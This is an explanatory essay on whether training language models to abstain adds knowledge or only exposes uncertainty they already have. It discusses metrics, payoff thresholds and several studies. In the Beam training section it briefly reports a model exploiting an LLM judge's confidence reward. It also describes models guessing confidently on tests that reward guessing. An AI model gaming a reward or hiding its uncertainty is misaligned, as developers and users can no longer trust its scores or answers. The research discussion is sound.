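# Whether calibrated abstention adds knowledge to a language model or only exposes uncertainty it already has

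## Knowledge, uncertainty and the choice not to answer

Calibrated abstention is the practice of having a language model decline a question when its answer would probably be wrong. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By default, it will answer almost any question, including those it has little basis for answering. Some of its answers are fluent but false, and these are usually called hallucinations. Developers can reduce their number by getting the model to reply "I don't know" more often, and a larger share of the answers it still gives are then correct.

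It is less clear what has improved when this happens. The model might have gained facts, become better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, or just be abstaining more often.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the question may have no answer, the model may be likely to get it wrong, or an answer may do harm. Only the risk of being wrong matters here, since a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still know how. The simplest case is a short factual question, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", which the model must answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way, using questions from public collections such as TriviaQA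 and instructing the models to reply with a brief answer or "IDK". Each response is then graded as correct, wrong or abstained. An answer counts as correct only if it matches a listed reference answer, so a true answer in unlisted wording counts as wrong.

### Counting the outcomes

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly, and selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. Full-coverage accuracy is the share of questions that it answers correctly when it must answer every one.

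Describing a model that abstains takes at least two numbers, such as its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Over all questions, the first model is correct 4.95% of the time and wrong 0.05% of the time, while the second is correct 72% of the time and wrong 8%. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. A fair comparison measures which model makes fewer errors at the same coverage, which is known as comparison at matched coverage.

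Studies define "hallucination rate" differently. Zhang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives the bold model a rate of 8%. Other evaluations divide wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions, which gives the same model a rate of 8 in 28, or 29%.

### Calibration and discrimination

To choose which answers to withhold, a developer needs a confidence score, which is any number meant to rise with an answer's chance of being correct. A score can be good in two separate ways.

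A confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of a model that claims to be 95 percent sure but is right only half the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

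A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, point out that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy has no calibration error but is useless. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will keep all the answers or none. They also note that a score can rank answers almost perfectly while its numerical values are badly off.

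Suppose the same model, with its 60 right answers out of 100, states only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 80% | 30 | 5 | 17% |

The imaginary model is terribly calibrated. Its average confidence is 91.7% and its accuracy is 60%, so its confidence is too high by 31.7 points on average. Real models can have gaps this large. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.318 for a model that answers using retrieved documents, and that model's accuracy also tended to rise with confidence while generally staying below it. The imaginary model is still decent at discriminating between correct and wrong answers. Pairing each of its 60 correct answers with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,699 of them and ties in 542.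 Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,699 + 271) / 2,400, or 0.82.

If we relabel the model's 99% confidence scores as 90%, its 95% scores as 70% and its 80% scores as 17%, the calibration error on these questions drops to zero, apart from rounding. But the order of the answers stays the same, so all 2,400 comparisons come out as before and the AUROC is still 0.82. A developer who wants to withhold the 30 least confident answers would still withhold the same 30.

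This holds for any rescaling that keeps the order of the confidence scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that such a rescaling leaves the set of accepted answers unchanged at each level of coverage, so selective accuracy stays the same too. In their experiments on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence scores, made the scores much better calibrated but did little to improve the choice of which predictions to withhold.

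A repair that groups many scores into a few bins creates ties, which lose part of the ranking and make discrimination worse. Temperature scaling does not always preserve order either. It divides the raw scores of all candidate answers by one constant before the network turns them into probabilities, and this can change how questions rank against each other. Suppose the top answer to one question scores 1 unit above its only rival, which gives it a probability of 73%, and the top answer to another scores 3 units above each of ten rivals, which gives it 67%. Halving the temperature doubles these gaps and raises the probabilities to 88% and 98%, so the second question now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot accept that such changes can bring small gains, but they consider the effect limited because it adds no information about any particular answer. Larger gains need a score that uses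 new information.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers read confidence off a language model in five main ways.

Token probability is the confidence measure that takes the least computation. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Zhang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, leaving out any earlier reasoning. This measure can make correct answers look doubtful, as when the model splits its probability between "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", which are both right.

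P(True) measures the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true. In a fresh prompt, the experimenter shows the model the question and its proposed answer, without a reference answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also uses a variant called P(IK), for "I know", in which the model is asked whether it knows the answer before one has been proposed.

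A different method measures agreement among samples. Zhang and colleagues draw ten more answers with some randomness, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0; if they split five and five, it is 0.69; if they all differ, it is 2.30. Low entropy counts as high confidence. Because answers are grouped by meaning, "Eliot" and "Evans", two names for the same novelist, can fall in the same group. The method requires ten extra generations per question, and Terven and colleagues mention that it cannot distinguish a mistake the model makes every time from a fact.

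A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, here to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues use logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the response. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Unlike the other methods, a probe needs a set of questions with answers already marked right or wrong.

Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is, as Moon does by having it report in a second turn the probability that its answer was correct. Such stated probabilities tend to be too high, according to the studies that Wen and colleagues survey.

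All five leave the answer unchanged and only attach a number to it. Terven and colleagues stress that learning a more informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold to it are separate operations. Discrimination depends on the first.

A developer can make a model abstain in two ways. Selective answering leaves the model unchanged and uses a filter to withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Abstention training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model itself sometimes answers "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues test older and newer versions of abstention training. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on reference answers, each followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on whether the original model got that question right. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and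 training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

In practice, anyone can move a filter's threshold at any time to get a different balance between coverage and accuracy from the same model, but a model trained to abstain usually has one fixed level of coverage. That may be a limit of current methods more than of the idea. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training scheme in which the user sets the required confidence and the model adjusts how often it answers.

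### When answering pays

Where should the threshold sit? That depends on what a mistake costs compared with a silence.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and an error 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* points on average. Abstaining earns 0.5, so answering scores higher on average only when *p* exceeds 0.5.

If an abstention earns *t* points, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error as before, the model should answer when *p* exceeds *t*. Other scales can be converted to this one. When a correct answer gains *g* points, an error loses *l* and an abstention earns nothing, the break-even point is *l* / (*g* + *l*). *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses +3 and −1 in one scheme and +1 and −4 in another, giving break-even points of 25% and 80%. TruthRL gives +1 for a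 correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so its break-even point is 50%. These payoffs are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0 (add one and halve). Ordinary exam marking, in which errors and blanks both earn nothing, has a break-even point of zero. Guessing then never lowers the score, so training or judging a model this way gives it no incentive to abstain.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and worked out how the system's error rate trades off against its rejection rate. Chow had taken a similar approach to character recognition in 1957.

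The break-even rule determines when a model should answer, but it requires a usable estimate of *p*, which calibration can help provide. If the model in the table above applies the threshold of 0.5 to its stated confidence levels of 99%, 95% and 80%, it answers everything and scores 60 points. If it applies the same threshold to the rescaled figures of 90%, 70% and 17%, it withholds the bottom 30 answers and scores 70 points, 55 for correct answers and 15 for abstentions. Rescaling improved the decision although it could not improve the ranking. Someone who had seen the table could have achieved the same result by keeping the original confidence levels and raising the threshold to 90%.

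Real models follow the rule poorly when it is only stated in the prompt. Moon put the payoffs in the prompt for 12 versions of small open models and varied the threshold *t*. The models responded to being offered the option to abstain, but hardly at all to the payoffs. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

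Training on the payoffs does not obviously fix this. Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to break-even points of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage differed by less than five points across the three rewards. This could partly be because nearly all of a model's answers have a chance of being correct close to 0 or close to 1, in which case moving the break-even point between those extremes would make little difference. But lowering the reward for abstaining did not reliably lead to more answers, and a model that applied the rule to fixed estimates of *p* would never behave like that.

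### One hundred questions, three improvements

The model with 60 right answers out of 100 can now improve in three ways.

The model withholds its 30 least confident answers, of which 25 are wrong and 5 are right. It answers the other 70 questions and gets 55 right, or 78.6%.

(b) The model ranks its answers better, and 29 of the 30 it withholds are now wrong. Of the 70 answers it gives, 59 are right, or 84.3%.

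(c) It learns ten facts it lacked and goes on answering everything. It gets 70 of 100 right.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Full-coverage accuracy | Points (1 / 0.5 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| (a) Changed threshold | 70 | 55 | 15 | 78.6% | 60% | 70 |
| (b) Better discrimination | 70 | 59 | 11 | 84.3% | 60% | 74 |
| (c) More facts | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 70 |

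In (a), only the model's threshold for abstaining has changed. Before the change, it gave the same 55 right answers and 5 more that it now withholds. The gain of 18.6 points depends on discriminating between right and wrong answers, because withholding 30 answers at random would on average remove 18 right ones and 12 wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 60%. But the model could already rank its answers this well, with an AUROC of 0.82, before the threshold changed. This case therefore fits the view that calibrated abstention exposes uncertainty a model already has.

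The change in (b) is of a different kind. At the same 70% coverage as (a), it withholds four wrong answers that (a) gave and gives four right answers that (a) withheld. No threshold on the old scores could do that. Rabanser and Papernot give the best possible selective accuracy as full-coverage accuracy divided by coverage, up to a maximum of 100%. Here that is 60 / 70, or 85.7%, so (b) is one swap short of that limit. With a perfect ranking and 60% coverage, every answer the model gave would be right, but it still could not answer any more questions correctly than it could at the start.

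Only in (c) can the model produce answers that it could not produce before. Yet (c) has the lowest selective accuracy of the three and earns the same points as (a), so a reader could not tell from the points alone whether the developer had taught the model ten facts or moved a threshold. The hallucination rate defined as the share of errors among all responses that are not correct is an even worse guide to added knowledge. It falls from 100% to 33% in (a), where 15 of 45 such responses are errors, and stays at 100% in (c), where the model never abstains and all 30 are errors.

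The claim that learning to abstain "adds knowledge" could sensibly mean (b) or (c), but not (a). In the ordinary sense, (c), the model can answer more questions correctly. Sense (b) is also more than a loose way of talking. Suppose two guides to a city would give you the same 60 true statements and the same 40 false ones, but only one of them can tell you which statements to check. Most people would say that this guide knows something the other doesn't, namely how far to trust each of his statements. They would also say that neither guide knows when the museum opens if its opening hours are among the 40 false statements.

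Part of the dispute over abstention is about what this word means. If a model has moved from (a) to (b), a researcher who means (c) can say it learned nothing, while one who means (b) can say it learned a good deal, even if they agree on every result. Other parts of the dispute would remain even if researchers agreed on a definition. A developer could reach (b) by training the model, or by leaving it unchanged and reading its confidence with a probe instead of from its token probabilities. If the probe works as well as training, the information was already in the model. Training also changes the weights that produce the model's answers, so a model that has learned to say "I don't know" may no longer give the same 100 answers if it is made to answer every question.

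## The view that abstention changes when a model answers, not what it knows

On the most deflationary account of abstention, a model that learns to say "I don't know" gains no facts. It has the same right and wrong answers as before, but now withholds some of them.

Suppose a model has *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, and it withholds *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones. It then gives *R* − *r* right answers, which can't be more than *R*. Its selective accuracy is (*R* − *r*) / (*R* + *W* − *r* − *w*), which rises whenever the withheld answers are right less often than the model's answers overall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a system that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions (such as the chemical symbol for gold) and a calculator to do arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.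 This system never hallucinates, even though it contains very little knowledge.

This arithmetic applies when a filter is added to an otherwise unchanged model. Abstention training could change the model's answers, so anyone defending the view also needs a reason to think that training leaves them roughly the same.

Part of the reason is the kind of fact these tests ask for. Kalai and colleagues analyse arbitrary facts, whose correct answers are random and independent from one question to the next. Birthdays are the standard example, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. A model trained on one set of such questions can learn their answers, but it gets no information about the answers to any others. It can still do better on new questions, but only by retrieving facts it had already stored and had been failing to produce, not by learning new ones.

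The same analysis explains why there are so many gaps. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has only learned to imitate its training text, has a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts. This minimum is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts three correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, two of these terms lower it from 20% to about 18%. The third measures how far the model's probabilities depart from its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model can escape the bound by departing from the text. For instance, if it says "I don't know" far more often than the text does, it makes fewer errors about birthdays without having learned any more of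 them.

### Why a model would guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of the tests developers use to evaluate them. Most of these tests are marked like ordinary exams, so a guess never loses points, regardless of how confident the model is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes two hypothetical models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score when only correct answers count. If both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and Model B guesses correctly on one in ten of the other 40, Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60. Model B also makes 36 errors, which don't affect its score. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that Model B knows more, although both models know the same facts.

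Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an abstention may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again trace unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests.

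OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the original paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, therefore rose from 24% to 46%, even though the newer model gave slightly fewer right answers. The models were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstention, but it would be a mistake to read the rise in selective accuracy as a gain in facts.

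Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) A single model can then be best at every target, because it can answer more or fewer questions as the instructions require. On this view, the user sets the abstention policy, and what the model knows stays the same.

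The incentive argument explains why a model that could abstain well might still guess, but it does not show that the model could abstain well. Under ordinary marking, a model that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong would also do best by guessing, and removing the incentive would not help it choose which answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which hint that the ability exists. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is easier to assign a probability to a choice among four letters than to a written-out name.

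Recent models still guess without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the wording predicted whether an answer was right only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. This could be because the models have learned to sound sure in tests or because they can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

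### How Reflection AI trained Beam to abstain

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states the deflationary view most directly and describes the training run on which it is based. Beam is an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work. Reflection AI first trained two specialised versions, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness, and then trained the final model to imitate both. Abstention training made up about 3% of the second version's reinforcement learning.

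Reflection AI wanted questions that Beam could answer only from memory, so it generated short questions from documents in the model's pretraining data. Each had a single answer, such as the year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his Greenwich Village studio (1948). It filtered out questions with changing answers, several valid answers or a false premise, and those the source document could not settle. Because the documents came from the pretraining data, a wrong answer would usually mean that the model had failed to retain or retrieve a fact, not that the fact had never been available to it.

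The starting model rarely abstained, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. Reflection AI used GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the responses are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

Reflection AI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. About two thirds of the examples were abstentions and one third were correct answers. They had to come from Beam itself, because another model's abstentions would reflect the limits of that model's knowledge, so Reflection AI used an earlier version of Beam that had already gone through some calibration training. This version responded to each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons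 before it answers. Reflection AI took abstentions from questions where most responses were abstentions and any others were errors. It took correct answers from questions where most responses were correct and any others were abstentions.

For the reinforcement learning, Reflection AI scored 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the question if all 16 earned the same reward. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low bands, it kept only questions with at least one abstention among the responses.

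The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If the model abstains on a question 12 times and answers wrongly 4 times, the average reward is 0.375. Each abstention is 0.125 above that average, so training makes abstaining more likely. If it instead answers correctly 8 times and abstains 8 times, the average is 0.75, and training makes answering more likely.

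This reward also favours correct answers over wrong ones, so training would have reinforced any additional correct answers the model began to find. That gives some weight to Reflection AI's report that the gain came from fewer errors rather than more correct answers.

Reflection AI first tried a reward with five levels, which were, from best to worst, a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. A language model judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model in training learned to exploit this. Reflection AI then switched to three levels and tightened the judge's instructions to penalize multiple or empty answers and count hedged answers as abstentions. This makes the score harder to game, but a response such as "possibly 1948, though I'm not sure" adds nothing to measured accuracy even when 1948 is correct.

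### What changed in Beam

Reflection AI tested the model on 117 held-out questions, grouped by how often the model had answered each one correctly in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. Confident errors became less frequent during training, while accuracy on the questions Reflection AI classed as known stayed roughly stable. Reflection AI also tracked accuracy and the hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct) on its held-out questions and on 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge and calibration. It summarizes the results as fewer hallucinations and more honest abstentions.

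The stable accuracy matters because a model can reduce its errors by abstaining more on all questions. If Beam had done that, it would have answered fewer of the known questions correctly.

At higher reasoning effort, the model gave wrong answers more often. Of the test questions it abstained on at low effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before the reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. Both settings use the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts, so this is good evidence that willingness to answer can vary independently of knowledge. The fall from 41% to 12% is harder to interpret, because the model abstains more after training and the two percentages are presumably shares of different sets of questions. Neither figure measures how many abstentions became right answers.

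Reflection AI concludes that calibration "changes when the model answers, not what it knows". It adds that the training does not teach new facts, and that it reduces the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of right ones.

The evidence for this view doesn't show what the trained model would have answered when it abstained, because neither Reflection AI's account of the calibration training nor its main evaluations include a run in which the model had to answer every question. Suppose the model got a question wrong in all 16 attempts before training and now abstains on it. It might still have the same wrong answer, or it might have the right one at 40% confidence, below the break-even point. Its accuracy on that question is zero either way. Stable accuracy on the known questions doesn't show which is true, because the model had the least to learn on those.

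The test is also small. If a third of the 117 questions counted as known, an accuracy near 90% on those 39 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about nine points. Comparing the same questions before and after gives a more precise estimate of the change, as does pooling the results of 20 training steps, which Reflection AI does. But pooling adds no questions, and a change of a few points on questions in general could easily go unnoticed.

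AA-Omniscience has more questions and an external judge, so it could have filled part of the gap. Reflection AI warns that a single index can hide the difference between too little abstention and too much, and says its evaluations report accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately. But the table of results gives only the index, on which Beam scores 10.8. On an index that subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, two very different models could both score 10.8, one with 45% right and 34.2% wrong, the other with 20% right and 9.2% wrong. The score is also for the final Beam, after it had learned to imitate both specialised versions, so it doesn't measure the abstention training by itself.

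### Changing abstention with a prompt

A prompt can't change a model's weights, so if a prompt alone makes a model abstain more and raises its selective accuracy, the improvement can't come from new facts in the weights. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried such a prompt in *I-CALM*. Unlike Reflection AI, they also made the model answer every question.

The prompt asks the model to state a confidence between 0 and 1, announces payoffs, and lists five principles, including telling the truth, making no assumptions without evidence and being responsible for one's words. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 70%. The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used in training.

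The instructions require the model to give its best guess even when it says "I don't know", so Zong and colleagues can count how many withheld answers would have been right. They score abstention by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, and a model that abstains at random scores 0.

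The next table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure people and things. It compares three versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before. All three include a request for the model's confidence. The last column counts the model's best guesses as answers.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers given, of all questions | Wrong answers given, of all questions | Full-coverage accuracy |
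|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for right and wrong answers | 84.8% | 51.4% | 44% | 41% | about 45% |
| The same, with a payoff for abstaining | 68.9% | 58.2% | 40% | 29% | 44.5% |
| The same, with the five principles | 56.4% | 64.5% | 36% | 20% | 45.0% |

Selective accuracy rose by 13 points, while full-coverage accuracy hardly changed. At each step, the model gave fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The deflationary view predicts this pattern, and the forced guesses make it possible to test that prediction. Zong and colleagues say they designed the method to improve the choice of which answers to give, not the model's factual competence.

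When a model lacks most of the facts, choosing better which questions to answer can't improve its accuracy much. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of questions, GPT-5 mini got 12.7% of its answers right when simply asked. With the full prompt, it kept 73.6% of its answers, and 12.9% of those were right. Even if it had withheld only wrong answers, its accuracy would have risen to just 17.3% (12.7% divided by 73.6%).

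The model did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, which moves the break-even point from 70% to 99.4%, but selective accuracy barely changed, going from 58.2% to 57.5%. When they raised the payoff for abstaining to 40 points, no answer was worth giving, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers that it had right. Moon's small open models were also insensitive to payoffs in the prompt. The prompt seems to change how readily a model answers, but only coarsely.

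One result suggests that full-coverage accuracy doesn't measure knowledge alone. When Zong and colleagues kept only the principle about making no assumptions without evidence, GPT-5 mini's full-coverage accuracy was 38.6%, compared with 45.0% with all five principles. The weights were the same, so the model can't have lost any facts. Perhaps its guesses were less careful. Forcing an answer is still the best available check on what knowledge a model has when it abstains, but the wording of the prompt can shift the result by six points. If a trained model does slightly better or worse under forced answering, training might have changed how it guesses instead of what it has stored.

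### Whether the sorting improved

Reflection AI found stable accuracy on known questions and fewer errors elsewhere. These results are compatible with either a new threshold on the old confidence scores or a better ranking of the answers. Adding more questions to the test would not answer this objection to Reflection AI's conclusion.

The argument from arbitrary facts doesn't rule out that abstention training teaches a model about its own reliability. Rewards on one set of questions carry no information about the answers to other questions, but they may well carry information about which kinds of question the model gets wrong. A model might learn from its training questions that it is usually right about metabolites and usually wrong about the founding years of studios, and apply this to questions it has never seen. A defender can accept this and still consistently hold that abstention training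 teaches the model no new facts.

To find out whether it did in Beam's case, Reflection AI could rank the untrained model's answers by a confidence score, set the threshold so that this model answers the same share of questions as the trained one, and compare their errors. Agreement among samples would be an obvious score, since the company had already drawn 16 responses to each of the 117 questions. It reports no such comparison, but Zhang and colleagues, working with other models, found that sampling-based scores match abstention training.

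Zong and colleagues compared their prompt with a simple filter at matched coverage. The filter withholds the answers for which the model states the lowest confidence under a plainer prompt. For GPT-5 mini, the filter did better, with a selective accuracy of 67.7% against 64.5% for the full prompt. The full prompt did better by less than a point for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 48.5% to 42.9% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 28.7% in the quality of abstention, is the mean of a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini and rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of it comes from Llama.

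The Llama result is nevertheless the most interesting of the three. With the full prompt, the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its stated confidence had under the plainer prompt. It did so without getting more answers right, since the shares that Zong and colleagues report imply a full-coverage accuracy of about 27% with the full prompt and 30% with the plainer one. The weights were the same under both prompts, so whatever allowed the model to choose better was already there, even though its stated confidence under the plainer prompt had not reflected it.

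A defender of the deflationary view can therefore answer the objection by accepting that a model may get better at choosing which answers to withhold, but attributing the improvement to information the model already had. This reply is hard to reject when the improvement comes from a prompt. For Beam it is only a possibility, because Beam's weights did change, and without the comparison at matched coverage, Reflection AI's results don't show whether the model started using an old signal or learned a new one.

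## The view that a model must learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A model improves when training leads it to withhold more of its wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, even if it gains no new facts. Some researchers count this improvement as learning in the full sense, because they consider information about which answers to trust a kind of knowledge. They hold that language models start with too little of this knowledge and acquire it by training on their own answers after someone has marked them right or wrong.

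There are reasons to expect ordinary pretraining to leave this gap. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that a language model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and that most people judge their own reliability badly on unfamiliar subjects. A model that imitated them perfectly would judge its own reliability just as badly. The training text also contains no record of the model's mistakes, because its writers had never seen the model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, contrast language models with human forecasters, who improve by writing down their predictions and checking them against events.

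### Training on marked answers

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to supply such a record. It added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each reference answer, depending on whether the model had answered the question correctly, and fine-tuned the model on the result. At test time, the model answers and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. The confidence score combines the probability of "sure" with that of the answer.

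They measured the result by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the answers from most to least confident, taking the share correct so far at each correct answer, and averaging those shares. If three answers come in the order right, wrong, right, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%. If the wrong answer comes first, it is 58%. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers in ten of twelve comparisons. The margin was under half a point on familiar subjects in the ParaRel dataset, but 17 points for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on familiar subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

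Higher average precision doesn't by itself show better self-assessment, though, because the score also rises when a model gets more answers right. A model that ranked its answers at random would score about 60% if 60% of them were right, and about 70% if 70% were. R-Tuning also trains the model on correct answers to questions it had missed, so it teaches facts and self-assessment together.

A variant of the method raises a different doubt, about whether the model is learning from the marks at all. Zhang, Diao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions on which the answers varied most, regardless of whether the answers were right. This version had the higher average precision in eight of twelve comparisons with the original. If a model can learn as much from its own inconsistency as from marks, the training may be teaching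 it to report uncertainty it already had.

Kapoor and colleagues separated self-assessment from facts by training models only to predict the marks. They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets and used six open models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version. Each model answered the questions, and then learned to predict from a question and its own answer whether the answer was correct. There were three designs:

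- The probe leaves the model frozen and trains a small neural network on the activations of its last layer.
- The second design adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter what the model computes on the way to that layer. Training can then change the features that the network reads.
- The third design keeps the adapters but puts the task into words. A prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the model learns to choose between "no" and "yes".

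They tested the designs on MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and as open-ended questions without the options, where GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers. Training gave better calibration and discrimination than prompting. On the open-ended questions, even the best untrained model had a much lower AUROC than the worst trained one. Agreement among ten samples gave well-calibrated scores that ranked answers poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) that sampling-based scores match abstention training.

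Across the six models, the calibration error averaged 10.8% and the AUROC 0.716 when training included a penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's. Without the penalty, the calibration error was 29.9%, but the AUROC was still 0.702. The penalty therefore mostly corrected the confidence scores, since training on answers marked right or wrong had already produced nearly all of the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

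Training on about 1,000 answers marked right or wrong was enough to beat the methods that need no training, and it worked almost as well as training on 20,000. So small a number limits how much the marks can have taught the model. Given a question and an answer, each mark carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand marks carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text. That is too little to list a model's mistakes across 57 subjects. Training on the marks could adjust which existing features the model relies on, but whatever it uses to judge an unfamiliar answer about anatomy must have come mostly from pretraining.

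### Reading a model and changing it

The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but not convincingly on open-ended ones, where good results required adapters and the worded prompt. A probe that succeeded there would have shown that the signal was already in the model. If a model succeeds only after its features change, training must at least have built the signal out of other things.

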